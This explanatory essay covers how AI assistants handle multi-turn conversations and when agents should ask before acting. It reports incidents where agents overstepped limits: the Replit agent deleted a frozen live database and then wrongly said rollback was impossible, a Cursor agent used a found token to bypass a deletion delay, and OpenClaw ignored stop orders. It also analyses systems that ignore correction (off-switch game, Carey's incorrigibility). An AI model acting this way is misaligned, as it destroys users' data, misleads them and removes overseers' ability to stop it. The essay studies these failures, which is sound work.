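To close the gap, Liu and colleagues added a "mediator", a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and successful requests. It raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A tool for remembering facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average to only 56.5%.

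Their criticism of the simulated users is fair, but they also argue that bigger or better-trained models cannot solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That does not fit this benchmark, where the user has revealed everything the model needs by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same information in one message. The mediator may also have succeeded because one of its rules was to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so the assistant received a request without its own earlier mistakes.

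An experiment by Laban and colleagues supports this second explanation. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four tasks when the user gave the pieces of each task one at a time, 76.6% when the user also restated them all at the end, and 90.9% when the user put the same pieces in a new conversation. The model had the same information from the user in the last two cases, but it scored about 14 points lower when it continued the old conversation.

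### Deleting the assistant's own messages

If the assistant's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced those replies with a placeholder and kept the user's messages. This recovered part of the accuracy lost when math problems were revealed in pieces.

They also had GPT-5.2 write new replies for 150 real conversations and looked for "context pollution", their term for errors and habits that spread from earlier replies. A language model judge flagged 14.3% of the new replies, most often because the assistant had continued with an earlier approach after the user asked for something different. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge flagged none of the cases they retested. This suggests that length alone was not the cause, but the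 test partly guarantees this result, since unrelated text contains no earlier answer to carry over.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a larger recovery on 107 database tasks with GPT-5.4-mini.

| What the model read before replying | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 53.3% |
| The user's pieces joined into one message | 63.6% |
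| The user's messages without the assistant's replies | 69.2% |
| A rebuilt task description and any earlier work judged correct | 75.7% |

The summary did not help because it preserved the mistakes. The best method uses a separate model to write the task description from the user's messages alone, then check the assistant's work against it. When that model also read the assistant's replies while writing the description, accuracy on a small set of hard math problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the assistant achieved without help.

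Laban and colleagues offer common advice for a conversation that has gone wrong: the user should ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. But the assistant writing that summary has read its own wrong guesses and may include them as requirements, so the user should check the summary for them. A new chat also offers less protection if the assistant has saved a wrong guess in memory that lasts between conversations.

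Deleting the assistant's replies fails when the user's messages do not contain the whole task. Someone who asks for a sharper second sentence is referring to a draft that the assistant wrote. In a simulated telephone-support task, the assistant's messages held the results of its diagnostic checks. Without those messages, the assistant repeated the checks until it ran out of steps, and all three models tested scored 0%. They did best with the full conversation, scoring between 68% and 79%. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes letting users edit or remove earlier turns, which would preserve the useful parts if users can find the mistake.

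### Finding the mistaken step

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci, which treats each exchange as an update that rules out some of the things the user might want. A wrong update can rule out what the user does want, and no later question will bring it back. Loci looks for the wrong update and tries to repair only that.

Suppose an assistant is looking for a flight and has recorded that the user wants to leave before 6 p.m., make no stops, and pay less than $400. The user had said "not before 6 p.m." The assistant offers the only flight that meets all three recorded requirements, and the user rejects it. If the user has not changed their mind and one of the remaining flights is right, at least one of the recorded requirements must be wrong.

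Loci calculates a weight for each remaining flight by multiplying one factor for each recorded requirement. In this invented example, the factor is 0.9 if the flight meets the requirement and 0.1 if it does not. Loci then divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get the flight's probability.

| Remaining flight | Recorded requirements it breaks | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening flight A | Before 6 p.m. | 0.081 | 0.32 |
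| Evening flight B | Before 6 p.m. | 0.081 | 0.32 |
| Cheap morning flight | No stops | 0.081 | 0.32 |
| Expensive morning flight | No stops, under $400 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

The probability that a recorded requirement is wrong is the total probability of the flights it excludes. That is 0.64 for the departure time, 0.36 for nonstop and 0.04 for the price. The system can delete a requirement that is very likely to be wrong, ask the user about one that might be wrong, or leave the record alone if nothing looks suspicious.

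Morosini and colleagues tested Loci in games of twenty questions, with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, playing both the assistant and the user. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to find the answer with Loci, compared with 41.8 when it started again and 20.2 when it checked its earlier updates from latest to earliest. Across four categories of object, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative. When each method checked every update it suspected, Loci also needed 41% fewer interactions than asking the same model to find its own mistakes.

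In dialogues about bookings and similar tasks, Loci needed 2.6 interactions and the best alternative needed 3.2. Deleting the suspect requirements without checking them did even better, because one direct question to the user could recover anything deleted by mistake. Whether to check or delete therefore depends on how easily the user can supply the information again.

Loci needs a list of everything the user might want. Such a list is realistic for flights, but much less so for a request to improve an essay. Loci also treats every rejection as evidence of a misunderstanding, so it could delete a correctly recorded requirement when the user has changed their mind.

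### How fast errors can compound

Imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, has a well-developed theory of how one error leads to others. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that makes T decisions in a row, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert would reach, the learner errs with probability ε. But an error can take it into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it may keep erring until the end. The learner has T chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to T steps, so the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as εT².

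In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a learner on situations it had reached itself, with an expert showing what to do there. Suppose the learner then errs with probability ε in those situations, and a single error adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterward. The extra loss over T steps is then at most about uεT.

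With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the limits are 25 and 0.5u. If an error adds at most 3 to the cost, the second limit is 1.5. Actual costs can be lower than these limits. For example, a learner with a 1% chance of making its first error at each step and no way to recover would spend about 11 of the 50 steps in error on average. The contrast is the same as in the earlier calculation of misreadings with and without repair.

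A conversation resembles this setting because the assistant's replies become part of its next input. An assistant trained mostly on conversations without mistakes may not have learned how to continue after making one. *Found in Conversation* (2026) applies a remedy related to the one from 2011. It gives a model tasks revealed in pieces over a conversation and trains its final answer to follow how the same model behaves when given the full instruction. It also trains the model to hold off answering in earlier turns. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on such tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

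However, T² growth poorly describes what Laban and colleagues observed. If new errors kept accumulating, splitting an instruction into eight pieces should do far more harm than splitting it into two. They tested this with 31 instructions and two models. Splitting an instruction into two pieces made performance much less reliable, and splitting it further made little difference. This looks more like one early guess persisting than errors steadily accumulating.

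The theory's constant ε is also unrealistic for a conversation, since the assistant knows least at the start and should be most likely to guess wrong then. The user can also recover from a wrong guess by objecting, editing the transcript or starting again, options that don't exist when a car leaves its lane. The constant u may therefore be small for a user who notices the error at once and large for one who has already acted on the answer.

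### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can avoid some wrong guesses by asking what the user means. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues defend answering before asking, because users typically expect an immediate provisional answer and find repeated questions unhelpful.

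Both views can be right, depending on what a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, and q the time it takes the user to answer a question. If the assistant guesses wrong, the user spends time r correcting it. There is also a probability s that the assumption survives the correction and spoils the result, at a cost of F. Assuming that the question would settle the matter, it is worth asking when

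p · (r + sF) > q

An assistant that is bad at dropping its assumptions needs to ask many more questions. Suppose that answering a question takes 10 seconds, correcting a guess takes 20, and a spoiled result wastes 10 minutes. If corrections always work, the assistant should ask only when its guess is more likely wrong than right. If 30% of wrong assumptions survive correction and spoil the result, the expected time lost to a wrong guess rises from 20 seconds to 200, and the assistant should ask whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.

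The simulations understate the drawbacks of waiting to answer, because their users always have the missing fact ready and never leave. Real users may not know what they want until they see a draft. Someone who asks for a poem for a friend's birthday may prefer a quick attempt to five questions about meter and tone. The assistant can also answer and state its assumption, as in "3 hours if none of them melt". This takes the user no extra time and marks the assumption as a guess in the conversation, which the assistant reads before its next reply.

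Asking questions also helps only with gaps the assistant recognizes. It would probably ask how many snowballs Jay needs, but it might never ask whether they melt. To correct that oversight, it needs the user to mention the melting, and it must be willing to work the answer out again.

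## Whether an assistant asks before it acts

When an assistant guesses wrong in a chat, the user can usually correct it in a reply or two. Many assistants can now also send emails, buy things and delete files, and a wrong guess by one of these agents may do far more harm. Asking first would prevent many such mistakes, but an agent that asked about every step would be little use.

### When a question is worth the interruption

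The reasoning about questions in a conversation also applies to actions. An agent should ask when p, the probability that it has misjudged what its user wants, times L, the loss if it acts on that misjudgment, exceeds c, the cost of asking:

p · L > c

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong and a question takes 30 seconds of the user's time. If the user could undo the mistake in 2 minutes, the expected loss from acting is 6 seconds, so the agent should act. If undoing it would take 10 hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the agent should ask.

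| Time to undo a mistake | Expected loss at a 5% chance of error | Chance of error above which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 seconds | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 5% |
| 1 hour | 3 minutes | 0.8% |
| 10 hours | 30 minutes | 0.08% |

Cutting the time to undo a mistake from 10 hours to 10 minutes reduces the expected loss as much as making the agent 60 times less likely to be wrong, and is often much easier.

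An undo feature helps only if someone notices the mistake while the feature still works. Suppose the user can reverse a deletion in 2 minutes during the first 48 hours, but needs 10 hours to rebuild the data after that. If users miss the deadline 10% of the time, a mistaken deletion takes an average of about 62 minutes to fix, and the agent should ask first. It should act without asking only if they miss the deadline less than about 1.3% of the time. A short message listing what the agent has just deleted would help, since reading it takes less time than answering a question.

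Users who keep approving harmless actions may stop reading the requests, as clinicians do with alerts. An agent can reduce this problem by asking once about a whole plan instead of about each step.

### What current agents ask about

An agent rarely has a good estimate of p, so companies mostly base their confirmation rules on the kind of action, which is a rough guide to L. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for a connected app. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, before making any change, only before higher-risk actions, or not at all. An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

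Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, also look for useful work without being asked. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that they do this background work with read-only tools. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. If the dot had been wrong, he would only have had to delete a draft, whereas a mistaken invoice sent without approval would have reached a client.

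*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can set custom rules for what a dot may do on its own, and that a separate check takes place before it acts. Agents that companies build for their staff need human approval by default for any action that changes data, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, though whoever builds the agent can change this.

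Other developers give similar advice. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* suggests telling the agent to ask before it sends any external email, and warns against rules that allow everything in the browser, because websites change. It also warns users not to rely solely on the automatic reviewer, which is a model too. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* cautions that the stop button may not work in time, and says that once an action has reached an external system, users should "consider it as done."

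These rules are blunt: one about emails treats a reminder to oneself like a message to a client, although a mistaken reminder is much easier to put right. But they do not depend on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty. ChatGPT's agent also has a "watch mode" for certain sites, which OpenAI says requires the user to supervise. The user then has much the same job as the driver of a partially automated car, with the same risk that they stop watching.

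### Deleted data that came back

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had frozen the project, which should have prevented any changes, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

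Lemkin had stated his wishes, so a better estimate of them was hardly necessary. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior.

The agent then made a second mistake. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said that rollback restores the whole project, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

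A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the live database in about nine seconds. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion also erased the backups stored with the database.

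Railway, the company that hosted the data, explained in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire account. Railway's dashboard gives people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its command through the programming interface, which carried it out immediately.

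Railway recovered all the data, though PocketOS was disrupted for about 30 hours. Railway keeps offsite backups in case of disaster, whether or not customers set up their own, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The delay makes it much less harmful for an agent to misjudge what its user has authorized, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgment. It should work well for a live database, since a business is likely to notice within 48 hours that its software has stopped.

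Some deleted data is harder to recover. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent deleted months of work on a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. In both database cases, the host had kept a copy that survived the deletion. Without that copy, the users would have needed the agent to ask before deleting their data.

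#### An instruction that disappeared

An agent told to ask before acting may still act without asking if it loses the instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety research at Meta, gave OpenClaw, a personal agent, access to her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but she described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026).

Yue explained, in an account reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and the condensed version left out her instruction. She sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept running commands.

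Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. A permission setting in the software that connects the agent to the email account would have blocked the deletion whatever the conversation contained. The test inbox was misleading evidence because it was too small to trigger the failure.

### Suggestions that become instructions

An agent can also adopt instructions its user never gave. Suppose a user mentions they are free for a friend's open house. The agent replies that it will accept that invitation, and from now on will accept any invitation when the calendar is clear. The user ignores this and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to a party on a free evening. The agent should ask before accepting, because the user never agreed to the new rule.

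This example comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which studies whether agents can distinguish their own suggestions from arrangements the user has accepted. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios about ten invented people and placed the scenarios in histories of 18 conversations over several months. They tested four models with several memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later.

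In the main test, each scenario came in two versions that differed only in the user's response to the suggestion. In the first, the user accepted it, and in the second, the user moved on to something else. An agent passed the pair only if it acted without asking in the first version and asked in the second. Its "sensitivity" was the share of pairs it passed, so an agent that always or never asks scores zero.

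No combination of model and memory scored above 0.23, while an agent that tossed a coin each time to decide whether to act or ask would average 0.25. Models that read the complete history instead of stored notes still scored only 0.03 to 0.14. In one scenario, all four models had the full history and sent a market report to a client anyway, although the user had never accepted the agent's suggestion to send such reports without approval.

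Some agents passed few pairs because they kept asking even after the user had agreed, so a low score does not always mean that an agent acts too freely. Ignored suggestions give more direct evidence of that danger. Across the four models, with either memory notes or the full history, an ignored suggestion raised the rate at which agents took the suggested action by 9 to 44 percentage points compared with no suggestion.

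Storing more in the agent's memory could make it carry out more of the suggestions that users had ignored. With a small Qwen model and a memory system called Mem0, it carried out 26% of them. Adding the text of the suggestions to its memory raised this to 53%, and also recording whether the user had accepted each one brought it back down to 29%.

Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to how agents write their notes. In one scenario, an agent suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject. The memory system recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a suggestion that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of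 the time.

Errors can compound in a similar way within a single conversation, but here the agent's suggestion outlasts the conversation, and the note doesn't show its source. A user who reads "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" in a list of memories might notice the mistake, but the agent has no evidence that it is wrong.

#### Recording what the user accepted

The researchers' remedy, Grounding Layer, keeps a separate record of each arrangement, with who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, Grounding Layer checks this record and the original conversations. If the user has not agreed, it blocks the action and the agent has to ask. The table gives results for two of the models. "Unauthorized actions" are cases in which the agent carried out an arrangement that the user had ignored or had limited to other situations.

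| Model and what it read | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Unauthorized actions before | Unauthorized actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, full history | 0.06 | 0.56 | 51% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Flash, LangMem notes | 0.17 | 0.36 | 30% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, full history | 0.13 | 0.49 | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, LangMem notes | 0.21 | 0.51 | 44% | 8% |

The remedy prevented most unauthorized actions, but the agents still failed around half of the pairs. By default, the remedy also lets the agent's action go ahead if the check breaks down. For a purchase or a deletion, it would be safer to block the action until the check works again.

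Chen and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. One experiment suggests that better reasoning helps most when the agent has a reliable record to reason about. Letting DeepSeek-Flash reason before answering raised its sensitivity only from 0.06 to 0.16 when it read the full history, but from 0.43 to 0.73 when the researchers told it which suggestions the user had accepted.

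Real users are also less clear than the invented ones. A sample of real chatbot conversations contained 395 cases in which the assistant proposed how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of these proposals without conditions and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases, they carried on with the proposed activity. Someone who replies "Email me the schedule" when an agent offers to book all their future classes as in-person sessions has agreed to something, but probably not to every future booking. By the cost rule, an agent should ask before it treats such a reply as permanent permission to spend money.

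### The off-switch game

The cost rule assumes that the user's answer is correct. People sometimes approve a harmful action or reject a useful one, and an agent that expects such mistakes has less reason to ask.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this problem with a simple model in which a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but the robot is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

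A perfectly rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for that person's decision therefore serves the robot's goal at least as well as acting immediately, and serves it better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is very confident that the action is good, because the person would stop the action only if U were negative.

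Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.96 and −20 with probability 0.04. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected value is 0.96 − 0.80, or 0.16. If it first asks a person who is always right, the expected value is 0.96, because the person stops every harmful action. The difference of 0.80 is the 4% chance of error times the loss of 20, which is p · L in the cost rule.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

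0.96(1 − q) − 0.80q = 0.96 − 1.76q

| Probability that the person is wrong | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Once q exceeds about 0.45, the robot does better by acting alone, which is sometimes the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the passenger should not have an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related result by Milli and colleagues. When people are not perfectly rational, a system with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally.

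The system may misjudge how often the person errs. If the true rate is 5%, deferring is worth 0.87, but a system that estimates 50% acts alone and gets 0.16. It also stops asking, so it no longer receives the answers that could correct its estimate.

A few questions might correct the system's estimate of the person's error rate, q. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to q being 0.50 and a 10% probability to its being 0.05. Its average estimate is 0.455, just high enough to make acting without asking look better. If it asked ten times and the person approved nine of the actions, the probability of the lower error rate would rise from 10% to about 81%, because a person who answered at random would approve only about half. A system that plans ahead would therefore ask, since each early question lowers expected value only slightly and the answers could improve many later decisions. A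 system that considers only the present decision would not ask, and neither would one that is certain q is 0.50.

The result also depends on assuming that people make mistakes equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed noisy rationality, which means people make worse mistakes less often. In this example, a noisily rational person would have to approve the harmful action about 41% of the time before the robot would do better by deciding alone. At that point, they would also be rejecting the useful action almost half the time. Noisy rationality gives the system a stronger reason to defer, but it would be the wrong assumption for someone who approves every request without reading it.

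All of this requires uncertainty about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot leaves its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty about their preferences. That uncertainty may not be enough on its own.

### A system that is wrong about what matters

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that an uncertain system can still ignore correction if the possibilities it considers don't include the true one. In his examples, the system is wrong about what the person values, but it correctly assumes that the person is nearly always right. The error is therefore not in q, which measures how often the person makes mistakes.

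In one example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The person knows which value is correct and can tell the system what to do. In one system out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the software calculates the two values as 2 and 54. The faulty system is still uncertain which value is correct, but it rates the risky action above the safe one either way, so nothing the person says can change its choice.

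The faulty system causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 per case. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever instructions the person gives. Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it. The system treats an order to stop as evidence about which of its two hypotheses is true, and under both of them it does better by continuing.

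Carey then considered a system with a built-in rule that it must shut down when told to, regardless of what it calculates is best. The person can choose the safe alternative and, if the system does something else, shut it down. This yields 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the system is correct and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The designers have to get one small rule right instead of foreseeing every way the system might be wrong about people.

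This supports the fixed confirmation rules that companies use for sending, buying and deleting. A rule that always requires approval for deletions works even when the agent is certain that the user wants the files deleted. The user's answers could also continue to show the agent when it is wrong.

A fixed rule protects only the routes it covers. Carey showed that a faulty system may avoid the situation in which the person could stop it, if it has another route to its goal. An agent can also bypass a safeguard without trying to avoid control. In the PocketOS case, Railway had put a 48-hour delay on the route people normally used, and the agent used a different one.

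## When a prediction changes the person it is about

A rule that makes an agent ask before acting works only if the user's answer can expose the agent's mistake. The answer may not expose it if the agent has already changed what the user believes. For example, an agent might praise a weak business plan and then ask whether to send it to investors, and the user would approve because of the praise.

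A model's prediction can change what people do. If a model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the clinic may give the patient a worse slot, and the patient may then decide not to come. The missed appointment then counts as evidence that the prediction was right.

### Retraining on a model's own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In one example, a bank judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant does default, the bank's records show a correct prediction.

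When their data changes, developers often retrain the model on newer data. But if the model caused the change, each new version changes people's behavior again.

Suppose a clinic predicts how many of every 100 patients will miss their appointments, and books extra patients to fill the gaps. The overbooking lengthens waits, which puts some patients off coming. In this invented example, the number who stay away is

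missed appointments = 10 + k × last prediction

where k sets how strongly patients react. The clinic retrains by using each result as its next prediction. If it starts by predicting none and k is 0.5, the results are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, settling at 20. If k is 1.1, they are 10, 21, 33.1 and so on, and they grow without limit, or in a real clinic until nobody comes.

With k at 0.5, the final prediction is exactly right. But half of the 20 missed appointments happen only because the clinic predicted them.

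Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, on the data that the previous model produced. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. For the clinic, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1. A model is stable if retraining it on its own data leaves it unchanged.

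The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. This matters for systems that act only when a score crosses a threshold, because a tiny change in the model can flip many decisions at once. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one-half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way around this by Farina and Perdomo, who showed that choosing at random among the successive models of a suitable learning algorithm is approximately stable, however people respond.

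*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available, with the largest average loss on the data it produces. This can happen even when ε is below γ/β, and retraining then reliably leads to the worst model. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable models are close to the best one when people react only weakly to predictions, but this guarantee gets looser as people react more strongly.

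The best model by this standard is the one that predicts most accurately, but the loss doesn't include the harm to a patient who gave up on seeing a doctor.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome treatment from patients who seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumors shorten survival, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now giving it to the patients who benefit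 less.

The usual test of such a model would not reveal the mistake. Researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the radiotherapy case with a model that helps patients. Each model divides patients into two equal groups and changes the treatment for one of them. Outcomes in the other group are the same before and after the model is used, with 70% surviving in the radiotherapy case and 10% having a heart attack in the second case.

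| Use of the model | Effect on patients whose treatment changed | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors | Survival falls from 50% to 30% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Give a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack | Risk falls from 40% to 15% | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The harmful model's AUC rises because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often, while the helpful model's AUC falls because the drug prevents many of the heart attacks it predicted. A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC fell would therefore keep the harmful model and drop the helpful one.

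Checking calibration gives a better warning. If a model is calibrated, half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival will survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 30% of them now survive, so the hospital can see that something has changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that stays calibrated after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. So a model can lose calibration whether it helps patients or harms them.

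The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would give patients with fast-growing tumors a 30% chance of survival, which would now be accurate but would make treating them look even more futile. These patients would keep dying early even though the model was calibrated and stable.

These results come from theory and simulations with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They don't show how often real models cause this kind of harm, though the harm in the simulations did not require extreme treatment effects. The results also make some published evaluations harder to interpret. The sepsis program that missed two-thirds of cases may predict badly, but a program like it could also score poorly if its warnings led doctors to prevent some of the cases it predicted. Van Amsterdam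 and colleagues criticize US and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well approved models predict, when it would be more useful to monitor what happens to patients.

### Overbooking and longer waits

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. It found that the best existing scheduling methods would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

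*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens. Machine learning software predicts how likely each patient is to come, and a second program builds the schedule that best balances patients' waiting time against the clinic's idle time and overtime. The most efficient schedule puts the patients least likely to come in double-booked slots or the slots right after them. If both patients in a half-hour slot arrive, one waits 30 minutes and the delay passes to the next patient. In the United States, poorer patients miss more appointments, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Testing the predictions for accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because they were accurate.

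The researchers compared four ways to reduce the gap.

| Change to the system | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | None |
| Assume that every patient is equally likely to come | None | 14% |
| Leave out data such as zip code and employment | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

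Leaving out social and economic data did not close the gap because the software still used each patient's history of missed appointments, which also correlates with race. If long waits discourage people from coming, that history partly results from earlier schedules. Shanklin and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, in which people who miss appointments find care harder to get or less worth seeking. The scheduling study measured waiting times but not whether patients later stopped coming, so its results can't be used to estimate k in a real clinic.

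The most successful change kept the same prediction but altered how the clinic used it. Using race explicitly raises legal questions that vary by place and use, although Shanklin and colleagues think US regulators are less likely to object to it in scheduling than in diagnosis. A clinic could also use the same prediction to decide whom to call with a reminder or offer a ride. If that helps a patient keep an appointment they were predicted to miss, the prediction turns out wrong, which is the result the clinic should want.

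### A warning system that depends on nurses' habits

Nurses who are worried about a patient check on the patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before blood pressure or laboratory results show anything wrong. CONCERN, an early warning system, in effect models the nurses' worry from these charting patterns to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Every hour, it updates a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see.

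In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERN for a year at each of two US health systems. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show its score and 37 to continue as usual, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays.

| First adverse event | Units with CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) |
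|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36% lower with the score. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely with the score after adjustment, which the researchers interpret as a sign that doctors acted sooner.

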